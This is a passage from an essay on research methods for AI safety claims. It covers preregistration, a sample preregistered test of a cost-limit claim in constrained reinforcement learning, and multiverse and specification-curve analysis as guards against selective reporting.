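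Of the 27 studies left, two followed their plans fully and one disclosed every departure. The other 24 had at least one departure that the article didn't fully disclose. These departures were most common in the statistical analysis (13 studies) and the rules for excluding data (12).

Many departures were harmless. One team had planned to test 80 children, recruited an extra one by mistake, and said so. Claesen and colleagues didn't test whether the undisclosed changes favored the researchers' hypotheses, so the 24 studies shouldn't be counted as cases of p-hacking. The researchers were also early adopters of preregistration, and the journal didn't review their plans. Practice may have improved since, though not by much in at least one field. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that 28% of the preregistered papers had no undisclosed departure.

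Preregistration has a longer record in medicine. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combined 70 articles covering more than 6,300 studies, nearly all of them medical, and estimated that 29% to 37% of studies had a main outcome that differed from the registered one. Some of those studies disclosed the change, but most of the articles don't report how many, so this is an upper estimate for undisclosed changes.

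*Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer* found that 23 of 101 trials had switched their main outcome, and none of the 23 mentioned it in the article. The reviewers could judge the effect of the switch in 16 cases. It favored a significant result in six of them but not in the other ten, which is a good reason not to assume bad intent when a researcher has changed something.

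Someone has to compare the paper with the plan, and it isn't enough to hope that reviewers will. The 2023 review describes a trial at medical journals that found no effect on discrepancies when peer reviewers were given information about each study's registration. *Discrepancy review* (2022) instead gave the job to one specific reviewer in a pilot with 21 manuscripts, and authors addressed most of the reviewers' comments. The pilot had no control group, but a machine learning conference could easily adopt the idea by having one reviewer compare the paper, the plan and the configuration file.

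### The retraction of a paper about rigor

In November 2023, *High Replicability of Newly-Discovered Social-Behavioral Findings Is Achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues) reported a high replication rate for new findings from studies that used practices such as preregistration and large samples. It concluded that this rate "justifies confidence in rigor enhancing methods." Some of the best-known advocates of preregistration co-wrote the paper.

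*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in September 2024, after a critique by Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer led to an investigation of more than seven months. Jessica (2024), one of the reviewers in the investigation, quotes the retraction notice in the blog post *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*. The notice lists several concerns, including that the researchers hadn't preregistered the measures and analyses behind the claim in the title, although the article stated that they had, and that they chose outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data.

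The notice doesn't address anyone's intentions, and with 17 authors, most of them could easily have assumed that somebody else had checked. The project had preregistrations, but they didn't cover the analysis that ended up in the title. The paper also said that preregistrations existed for the pilot studies, but Jessica searched for them and found only a handful.

A preregistered safety paper can make claims that its plan doesn't cover, without anyone lying. Suppose a team registers a test of average return, then likes the safety costs it measured and puts "safe" in the title. The safety claim wasn't preregistered, even though the study was. Readers should therefore check which sentence of the plan corresponds to each claim. A simple fix is to cite the relevant line of the plan next to each headline result.

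### Two workshops in machine learning

Machine learning has tried registered reports on a small scale. The first trial was in computer vision in 2019, and the NeurIPS conference hosted workshops on preregistration in December 2020 and again in 2021. The motive, according to *The pre-registration workshop* by Albanie, Henriques and colleagues, is that the field rewards papers that beat the best existing score, so researchers leave out negative results and other groups waste time repeating the same experiments.

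Researchers first submitted a proposal of up to five pages with no experimental results, so reviewers had to judge the argument and the experimental design. Researchers whose proposals were accepted then ran the experiments and wrote a full paper. NeurIPS's *Pre-registration in a nutshell* (2021) recommends at most four extra pages on the experiments.

The 2020 workshop produced a volume of 23 papers. Judging by the titles, two are about reinforcement learning and none tests whether an agent keeps to a safety constraint. The 2021 workshop also produced a volume, with a *Preface* by Albanie, Henriques and colleagues (2022). So the format works for machine learning at the scale of a workshop, but *Reproducibility* (2025), which argues for mandatory preregistration, notes that publication venues for AI research don't require it.

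Bell and Kampman point out that reviewers of a registered report can spot a flawed design before anyone runs the experiments, which should be especially useful when computing is expensive.

### Vaccaro's template for experiments with AI agents

Vaccaro (ICML 2026) proposes a preregistration template with fields for the system prompt and the retry limit, which plans for psychology experiments lack. The template is for behavioral experiments on language models in general, but nearly all of it applies to safety tests.

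| Part of the plan | What the researcher fixes or discloses |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, plus the access date for a commercial model or the exact checkpoint for an open one |
| Settings | Temperature, random seeds, maximum tokens, time limits, retry limits |
| Prompts | The full text, word for word, including system messages and examples |
| Pilot history | How many prompts the researcher tried, which models, and whether early results shaped the hypotheses |
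| Confirmatory analysis | Main outcome, statistical test and the rule for interpreting it |
| Model graders | The grader's version and prompt, and what happens when graders disagree or refuse |
| Exclusions | How to treat malformed, refused or filtered responses |
| Robustness checks | Every variant the researcher will run, with a promise to report them all |
| Sharing | Whether and where to publish raw outputs, data and code |
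| Attestation | A statement that data collection hasn't started |

The pilot history is the most original field. A researcher who tried fifteen prompts before registering the sixteenth hasn't done anything wrong, since finding a workable prompt is part of designing the experiment. But the sixteenth may be the one that happened to give the expected answer, and readers need to know how many prompts were tried to judge how likely that is.

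The template also allows staged plans. For example, a researcher can write that the prompts will get longer if accuracy in a pilot is below 20%, and that the tasks will get harder if it is above 90%. The researcher has to write this rule before running the pilot. For a safety test, I would add fields for the version of the benchmark, the names and descriptions of the tools, and whether a partly successful attack counts as unsafe.

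*Aegix Pulse* (2026) gives an example of such a commitment for a system under active development, although it concerns an AI writing tool and not agent safety. Before the formal test, the researchers fixed the dataset, the evaluator, the scoring rules and the conditions for stopping. They limited the number of changes they could make to the system and kept a record of every failed attempt. Once they had seen the dataset, they ruled out using its cases to improve a later version of the system and then again as independent evidence.

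### A sample plan for a cost-limit claim

Here is a one-page plan for an imaginary method A. The numbers are examples, but a real plan should be about this specific.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Policies trained with method A have an average cost of at most 25 per episode on the task below. |
| Task version | Level 1 Goal task, Point robot, Safety-Gymnasium (release number and code commit). 1,000 steps, new random layout each episode, default lidar, no modifications. |
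| Cost and limit | 1 per unsafe step, undiscounted. Test limit $d = 25$. Both methods train with a limit of 20. |
| Main measure | Average cost of the final policy after 10 million steps, over 100 test episodes per seed, averaged over seeds. |
| Also reported | Return, share of seeds with an average cost above 25, average cost of the worst 10% of episodes, cost rate during training. |
| Seeds | 30, the same for both methods. A script in the repository calculates them from the national lottery draw four weeks after registration. |
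| Tuning budget | 25 settings with three runs each for method A, and the same for PPO-Lagrangian, from the attached ranges. Pick the highest return among settings with an average cost of at most 20, or the lowest cost if none qualifies. Tuning ends before the draw. |
| Earlier work | 60 runs of method A on this task and 10 of PPO-Lagrangian. We tried four versions of method A and dropped three because their cost was too high. |
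| Exclusions | None based on cost or return. If a machine fails, restart with the same seed and report it. If training diverges, test the last saved policy. |
| Failure | The claim fails if the upper end of the one-sided 95% confidence interval for the main measure is above 25, or if the average return is below 10. |

Drawing the seeds from a lottery held after the plan is registered prevents researchers from choosing seeds whose results they have already seen. If the plan simply listed seeds 1 to 30, nobody could tell whether the researchers had already run seeds 1 to 500 and picked a lucky stretch.

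Because of the gap between the two limits, a method that meets its cost limit can still fail the test. With 30 seeds and a standard deviation of 10 between them, the average has to be below about 21.9 to pass. A method with a true average of 24, just within its permitted cost, would pass only about one time in eight. With a true average of 20, it would pass about 85% of the time. Researchers who want to show that an agent meets a limit therefore need to aim below it, and they should decide in advance how far below. Otherwise they may be tempted to relax the test when a method that meets the limit fails.

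The minimum return is there because a robot that never moves would otherwise pass.

The plan would take an afternoon to write and calls for 150 tuning runs and 60 final ones. At the 23 core-hours per run that Spoor and colleagues needed, the runs would take about 4,800 core-hours, or just under two weeks on a 16-core machine.

### "But our research is exploratory"

Most work on new training methods is trial and error, and it would be silly to demand a plan for every idea someone tries. Some psychologists doubt that preregistration is useful for computational modeling at all, as Bell and Kampman acknowledge. They answer that a researcher who can't predict the best hyperparameters can still register the range of values to search and the search procedure.

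*Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, a post on a statistics blog, describes a two-part preregistration form. Researchers fill in the first part before they train a model, and the second after training but before they open the test data. Six PhD students tried the form on the problem of predicting depression in teenagers. They struggled with the first part, presumably because they were used to making some of the decisions it required as they worked.

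I think safety claims depend on the second phase. A team can explore freely for a year, then freeze the method and register one final test. Vaccaro similarly accepts exploration as long as the paper labels it. The objection therefore applies to registering everything, but not to registering the experiment behind a claim like "method A satisfies the safety constraint." If no such experiment exists, the paper can say only that the results look promising.

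*Reproducibility* cites a survey in which researchers reported that preregistration made projects longer and more stressful, though on the whole they recommended it. Preregistration doesn't seem to delay publication. In the comparison by van den Akker and colleagues, journals took about 258 days to accept preregistered papers and 269 to accept the others.

### "The model will be gone by then"

Those 258 days are a serious problem for registered reports on commercial models. Anthropic alone published at least seven system cards in 2026. If a journal took eight months to approve a plan that named a specific model, that model might no longer be of interest, or might be unavailable, by then.

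Plain preregistration avoids the wait, since a researcher can upload a plan and start testing the same day. But it skips the review, which seems to be the effective part. As a compromise, reviewers could approve a protocol that gives a rule for choosing models instead of naming one, such as "the newest public version from each of these four developers on the day testing starts." The same protocol could then be used for several years of models. A team at an AI company could also do this internally, with reviewers from another department and a one-week deadline.

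Models can also change without a change of name, so Vaccaro asks for the access date and recommends keeping complete logs of inputs and outputs.

### "Anyone can run it first and register later"

The objection I find most difficult comes from the economist John Horton and co-authors, whom Vaccaro quotes. They doubt that preregistration has much benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. A researcher could run every version, register the one that works, and run it once more.

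Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make registration more necessary, because cost no longer discourages people from searching for a favorable result. Vaccaro also argues that the template discourages cheating because it asks for the pilot history and a signed statement, and a false statement is riskier than a vague paper. This is fair, but it depends on honesty and memory. People who have been adjusting prompts for three months may sincerely not know how many they tried.

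An earlier search does less harm if the final test uses new data. In constrained reinforcement learning, new seeds provide new data, so 30 new agents give an unbiased estimate for the registered setting, even if it did well in the search by luck.

Preregistering a test of a language-model agent can fail to correct for selection if the test reuses the same scenarios. Suppose a team tries 15 system prompts on the same 100 scenarios, and with every prompt the agent would behave unsafely in 10% of all possible scenarios. If failures are independent from prompt to prompt, the best-looking prompt will have a measured unsafe rate of about 5%. If the team then preregisters that prompt and reruns the same 100 scenarios, and the agent does roughly the same thing each time it meets the same scenario, the result will again be about 5%. On 100 new scenarios, it would be about 10%.

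The team needs scenarios that it has never used, and ideally has never seen. Someone else could write them and keep them private until the team has registered its plan. The drawback, which *Aegix Pulse* accepted, is that a set of held-back scenarios works only once, because afterward the developers know what's in it and someone has to write another. Simulated arenas are much easier to replenish, because the software can keep generating new layouts unless someone has fixed the layout to save time.

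The other option is to let a third party run the test. The researchers hand over the code and the plan, and an outside group picks the seeds or scenarios, runs everything and publishes the result. This removes most opportunities for selection after the handover, including the one that preregistration can't easily prevent, where a team registers five plans and mentions only the one that succeeded. But it costs money, and the outside group must be able to run somebody else's code and have the right to publish a bad result.

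For an ordinary academic paper, I would settle for a registered plan, new seeds drawn by lottery, and a reviewer who compares the plan with the paper. A company that wants to cite a safety score to justify releasing an agent to millions of people should do more, and having an outside group test the agent on held-back scenarios seems like a reasonable minimum.

The tested claim is still narrow. The sample plan would cover only one task, one cost limit and one training budget, and another team could have registered a different, equally sensible plan and reached the opposite conclusion. Vaccaro suggests registering a set of specifications in advance, along with the rule for combining their results.

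## Multiverse analysis

In a multiverse analysis, a researcher with several reasonable specifications runs all of them, or a fair sample, and reports every result. Readers can then see whether a claim holds under most reasonable choices or only a few.

### The five steps

Steegen et al. (2016) introduced the method by reanalyzing two studies by the psychologist Kristina Durante and colleagues. Durante's team had reported that women's religious and political attitudes differ with the phase of the menstrual cycle, and that the difference runs in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships. The reanalysis had five steps:

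1. List the choices. Steegen et al. considered five, including which days of the cycle count as fertile and who counts as single.
2. Justify the options for each choice. Where possible, they took alternatives from other papers by Durante and her collaborators, who had used five different definitions of the fertile days.
3. Remove combinations that contradict themselves. For example, an analyst shouldn't exclude women based on the cycle length they reported and then use a different, calculated length to predict their next period. This cut the number of combinations from 180 to 120 in the first study and from 270 to 210 in the second.
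4. Run the same analysis on every remaining version of the data.
5. Report the whole distribution of results.

| Outcome | Original p-value | Share of specifications with p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Religiosity, study 1 | 0.012 | 6% of 120 |
| Religiosity, study 2 | 0.004 | 42% of 210 |
| Fiscal attitudes | Not significant | 8% of 210 |
| Social attitudes | 0.001 | 49% of 210 |
| Voting preference | 0.004 | 46% of 210 |
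| Donation preference | 0.002 | 57% of 210 |

The first result looks like a product of the chosen specification, because about 5% of specifications would be significant on average even if there were no effect. The results near 50% are harder to interpret. For social attitudes, most of the disagreement came from one badly worded answer, "dating or involved with only one partner." The effect was nearly always significant when analysts counted these women as single, as the original paper did, but not when they counted them as in a relationship. A clearer question would have removed that choice and left only 40 and 70 combinations.

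### How to read a specification curve

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, who ran the false-positive simulations described earlier, developed a closely related method in *Specification Curve* (2015). Researchers identify the specifications that are justified, valid and not redundant, plot all the results, and then test whether the results as a whole are consistent with no effect.

The upper panel of the plot shows the estimate from every specification, sorted from lowest to highest. The lower panel has a row for each option, with a mark beneath every estimate whose specification includes it. For a safety claim, the upper panel could show each specification's average cost divided by its cost limit, with a line at 1. A reader would first look at where the curve crosses the line, then check whether the marks in any row fall mostly on one side of that crossing. If nearly all the marks for a fixed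 layout are on the safe side and nearly all those for random layouts are on the unsafe side, the verdict depends on the layout.

The plot works well for a hundred or so specifications but has weaknesses with thousands, so Krähmer and Young (2026) proposed an alternative in *Visualizing vastness*.

### Two disputes in machine learning

*Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (Bell, Kampman and colleagues, 2022) brought the method to machine learning. Settings such as the learning rate can take any value in a range, so nobody can run every option. Bell and colleagues train models at initial points spread across the range, then fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result at untested points and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. They choose the next points to reduce total uncertainty as much as possible, and repeat. Ordinary tuning would concentrate on the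 best region instead. In a small demonstration with a tumor classifier, tuning suggested a single good region, while exploration with the same number of trials revealed a long plateau of good settings.

Their first case study compares optimizers, the rules that update a neural network's weights. In 2017, Wilson and colleagues reported that an older optimizer, SGD with momentum, beat the popular Adam. Two later replications found that tuning $\epsilon$, a small constant in Adam that people usually ignore, removed this advantage. Bell and colleagues compared the optimizers on one image-recognition task at 96 combinations of learning rate and $\epsilon$. SGD was more accurate over a large range of learning rates above about 0.001, and Adam was more accurate at lower rates. The learning rate accounted for about 99% of the variation in the gap between them, and $\epsilon$ for almost none. The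 2017 claim therefore depended on the learning rate, and the results gave little support to the replications' explanation.

However, each combination gave both optimizers the same learning rate. Researchers normally tune the rate separately for each optimizer, because the best rates are often quite different. The size of the region where SGD won is therefore a poor guide to how often it would win in practice. Bell and colleagues conclude that the choice of optimizer may matter little with a suitable learning rate.

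The second case study concerns batch size, the number of examples a network processes before each update. Several papers had reported that networks trained with large batches do worse on new data. Bell and colleagues varied the batch size from 16 to 8,192, along with the learning rate, the network design and the dataset. On two of the three datasets, accuracy held steady with all three designs as long as the learning rate rose with the batch size. After accounting for the learning rate, the team found no consistent evidence that large batches make networks do worse on new data.

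The evidence for this second conclusion is weaker. Of 224 trials, 124 failed to converge or didn't fit the training data closely enough to count. No model learned anything useful on the third dataset. The formal test favored a joint effect of batch size and learning rate by only 1.7 to 1, or about 3 to 1 without the third dataset. Bell and colleagues also trained only one model per setting, so they couldn't separate the effect of a setting from that of the seed. On the other hand, the whole project used 1,138 GPU hours and cost roughly $775.

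### One experiment in 2,430 versions

Vaccaro's simulation of anchoring in language models shows how widely results can vary. It combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a sensible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions, and two rules for outliers, for a total of 2,430 specifications. Each specification produced an anchoring index. An index of 0 means that the anchor had no effect, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The results ranged from negative values, where the models moved away from the anchor, to more than 1.

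A researcher could pick three models from different companies that all showed human-like anchoring and present them as a robustness check. Every number would be correct, and the finding would look general.

But much of this range may come from differences between the nine models, with some anchoring and others not, rather than from the experimenter's choices. The spread across each model's 270 specifications would be a better measure of how much a claim about that model depends on the experimenter. The range also doesn't show how common the extreme results were. Vaccaro presents the simulation as an illustration and draws no conclusion about whether language models really anchor.

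### Finding the choices that matter

If the results vary a lot, the next step is to find out which choices are responsible. The usual approach is to fit a statistical model that predicts the result from the choices, then check which choices its predictions depend on. *One model many scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2024) takes this approach in a multiverse analysis of fairness scores, which measure whether a model treats groups of people differently. Its aims are to prevent "fairness hacking," where someone picks the evaluation that makes a model look fair, and to find out which design decisions influence the scores.

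This approach works only if the statistical model fits. Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues (2026), in *Pinpointing Pivot Points*, found that a linear regression captured about 82% of the variation in the menstrual-cycle multiverse. It captured only 49% in another well-known example, which has 1,728 specifications of a study on whether hurricanes with feminine names are deadlier. Their alternative, called DECIDE, uses the results directly:

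1. Group the specifications that agree on everything except the choice in question.
2. Measure how much the results differ within each group.
3. Summarize those differences across all the groups.

With variance as the measure of difference and the mean as the summary, the total importance of choice $i$ is

$$\text{Total}(i) = \operatorname{mean}_{b}\Big(\operatorname{Var}_{j}\, f(j, b)\Big)$$

where $f(j,b)$ is the result with option $j$ for this choice and the combination $b$ of all the others. Reversing the order, so that the researcher averages over $b$ first and then takes the variance between options, gives the main effect, which is what the choice does on its own.

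A made-up example shows why the difference matters. Suppose an agent has these average costs:

| | Small multiplier step size | Large multiplier step size |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed layout | 20 | 30 |
| Random layout | 30 | 20 |

The average cost is 25 for both layouts, so the main effect of layout is zero. But switching the layout changes the cost by 10 at either step size, and with a limit of 25, this always changes whether the agent is judged safe. The layout's total importance is 25, the variance of 20 and 30. The hurricane study has a real example: whether the analyst takes the logarithm of storm damage ranks third of seven choices by total importance but last by main effect. In the menstrual-cycle multiverse, relationship status ranked first and had its effect mostly independently of the other choices, which agrees with what Steegen et al. found by inspecting the results.

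A worst-case version of the importance measure may be more useful for safety. It is the largest range found within any group. Rewolinski and colleagues built an artificial multiverse of 4,096 specifications in which one choice reduces accuracy by 0.30, but only when six other choices are set a certain way. The reduction occurs in 32 specifications. That choice ranks last of twelve by average importance but first by the worst-case measure.

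DECIDE can rank only the choices that the researcher included, and it needs the result of every specification.

### A multiverse for a cost limit

Here is a possible multiverse for the claim that method A, a Lagrangian method, satisfies the safety constraint on one task. Earlier sections describe precedents for most of the options.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Time step | Original, or 2.5 times as long |
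| Episode length | 1,000 or 400 steps |
| Layout | New for each episode, or fixed |
| Cost limit | Unsafe on 1%, 2.5% or 5% of steps |
| Learning rate of the multiplier, $\eta$ | 0.01, 0.035 or 0.1 |
| Selection rule | Final policy, or the checkpoint with the lowest cost, retested on new episodes |

The cost limit is a share of steps so that it is comparable across the two episode lengths. There are $2 \times 2 \times 2 \times 3 \times 3 \times 2 = 144$ specifications, which with ten seeds each require 1,440 runs per algorithm and task. Spoor and colleagues needed 23 core-hours per run. At that rate, running all specifications for one algorithm on one task would take almost three months on a 16-core machine.

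Half of that training is unnecessary because the selection rule applies after training, so a single run with saved checkpoints can cover both options. The remaining 720 runs would take about six weeks, or roughly five days on one GPU with a simulator as fast as the one behind CRAX. Five methods on eight tasks would still need 28,800 runs, so most teams would have to choose one or two tasks.

Suppose the results look like this, where a specification passes if its average cost is within its limit:

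| | Final policy | Lowest-cost checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed layout | 30 of 36 pass | 36 of 36 pass |
| Random layout | 6 of 36 pass | 24 of 36 pass |

Overall, 96 of the 144 specifications (67%) pass. A paper that reported only this share would omit the most useful finding, that the method usually fails on new layouts unless someone picks the checkpoint. The paper should therefore report the share for each option and for any combination that changes the verdict. It should also report how far each specification is from its limit, how much reward the agent earned, and how many seeds exceeded the limit.

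Even if every specification were as unsafe as the earlier example method, which had a true cost of 30, about eight of the 144 would pass by chance.

Sampling reduces the number of runs needed. A random quarter of the specifications (36, or at most 360 runs) would estimate the overall share to within about 13 percentage points. Choosing the sample so that every option appears equally often would make comparisons between options more precise. A team could also use the Gaussian process method to decide what to run next, provided it checks that the model's predictions fit. But a sample can easily miss rare dangers. If only one of the 144 specifications led to a disastrous cost, a sample of 36 would miss it 75% of the time.

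Readers may benefit without seeing every result. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) found in a study with 48 participants that people relied less on an extreme result from an AI data analyst when they saw alternative analyses next to it, and that showing more alternatives had diminishing returns.

A multiverse analysis of a language-model agent often needs fewer runs than it has specifications. Suppose a tester tries three system prompts, two sets of tool names, two graders and three ways of treating tool failures. That makes 36 specifications, but only the prompts and tool names require new runs. The tester can run the agent under those six conditions and rescore the same transcripts with each combination of grader and tool-failure treatment.

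### Who decides what is reasonable?

The most obvious objection to multiverse analysis is that researchers choose which options to include. A team that wants its method to look safe could include three easy layouts and one hard one.

*What's a multiverse good for anyway?* (Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, 2026) recounts a dispute over the choices that go into a specification curve. Orben and Przybylski ran specification curves on three large surveys and concluded that any association between teenagers' technology use and their well-being is small. Twenge and colleagues questioned some of the choices, ran their own specification curve on the same surveys, and found a substantial negative association between girls' social media use and their well-being.

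Bell and colleagues reply that choosing a range is more principled than choosing a single point, and that critics can easily add to a published list. That seems right, but the critics then have to pay for the extra runs. *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* (2025) recommends letting other people propose the choices instead. For a safety benchmark, the developers of competing methods would be good to ask, since they have a reason to suggest settings where the new method might fail.

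### Specifications that change the question

Adding some specifications makes a multiverse analysis worse. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) warn in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* that real effects can disappear in a mass of poorly justified alternatives. One multiverse in political science had 3.6 billion specifications, according to *IPMAN* (2026), and its creators concluded that research in the field isn't robust. Rohrer and colleagues describe a reanalysis in which Katrin Auspurg first settled on one precise question. This left many of the specifications unjustified, and those had produced much of the variation.

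In safety research, the opposite problem can also occur, when easy specifications hide a real danger. The fixed layouts in the example raise the overall share from 42% to 67%. They also test a weaker claim, as explained earlier, so it would be better to report two multiverses of 72 specifications, one for each layout rule. The episode length raises a similar issue, because 400 steps at the original time step cover only 40% of the original simulated time.

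Whether to keep a doubtful option depends on the purpose of the analysis. Rohrer and colleagues distinguish between using a multiverse to criticize a study, to persuade readers and to draw conclusions about the world. A critic who wants to show how much published safety scores could vary should include fixed layouts, because researchers have used them under the benchmark's usual task names. Someone deciding whether to put a robot in an unfamiliar building should exclude fixed layouts.

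### Why 67% is not a probability

Specifications share data and code, so they aren't independent pieces of evidence, and some deserve more trust than others. A 67% pass rate across specifications therefore doesn't mean there is a 67% chance that the method is safe. Rohrer and colleagues, citing a survey of multiverse reports by Hall and colleagues, call this misreading the "illusion of probability."

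The share of specifications that pass also depends on which ones the researcher lists. If the researcher added a second fixed layout and the agent did equally well in it, 162 of 216 specifications would pass, or 75%, even though the agent's safety would not have changed.

Hall and colleagues suggest treating every result from a justified specification as possible, however rare. This suits safety claims, where a single credible failure may matter more than many passes. It also makes the choice of specifications more important, because one unreasonable specification could make any method look dangerous.

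Researchers also disagree about averaging. Steegen et al. suggested the mean p-value as a reasonable first summary when all the options seem plausible. *The role of e-values in multiverse analysis* (2026) advises against averaging effects across specifications in most cases, and recommends reporting each one with a correction for the number of tests. Averaging costs would be flawed because very safe results in a fixed arena could cancel out violations in random ones.

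Rohrer and colleagues conclude that multiverse analysis is valuable as long as nobody takes it too seriously. The group includes Andrew Gelman, one of the method's inventors. Their conclusion is a good reason to use a multiverse to look for weaknesses in a safety claim rather than to certify the claim.

### Preregistering a multiverse

Preregistration limits selective reporting, and a multiverse analysis measures how much a result depends on the choices behind it, so neither replaces the other. Steegen et al. point out that readers of a preregistered study still see only one combination of choices. If a team preregistered a test with a fixed layout and its agent passed, only a multiverse would show whether the pass depends on the layout. But a team could also run several multiverses and publish only the most flattering one, or leave out a multiverse that doesn't support its conclusion, a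 risk that Rohrer and colleagues acknowledge.

A team can avoid both problems by preregistering the multiverse, as Vaccaro suggests, and reporting every result. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) also advises researchers to include a multiverse, preferably preregistered, in their own study. A multiverse analysis run by critics after publication can feel like an accusation, although the aim is to learn under which conditions the result holds.

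Suppose the plan combines results by requiring a pass in all 36 specifications with random layouts and the final policy. A method with an independent 95% chance of passing each one would pass all 36 only about 16% of the time. A more practical plan would name one main specification, which has to pass the strict test from the sample plan in the previous section. The paper would then list, next to the headline result, every other specification that exceeded its limit and by how much.
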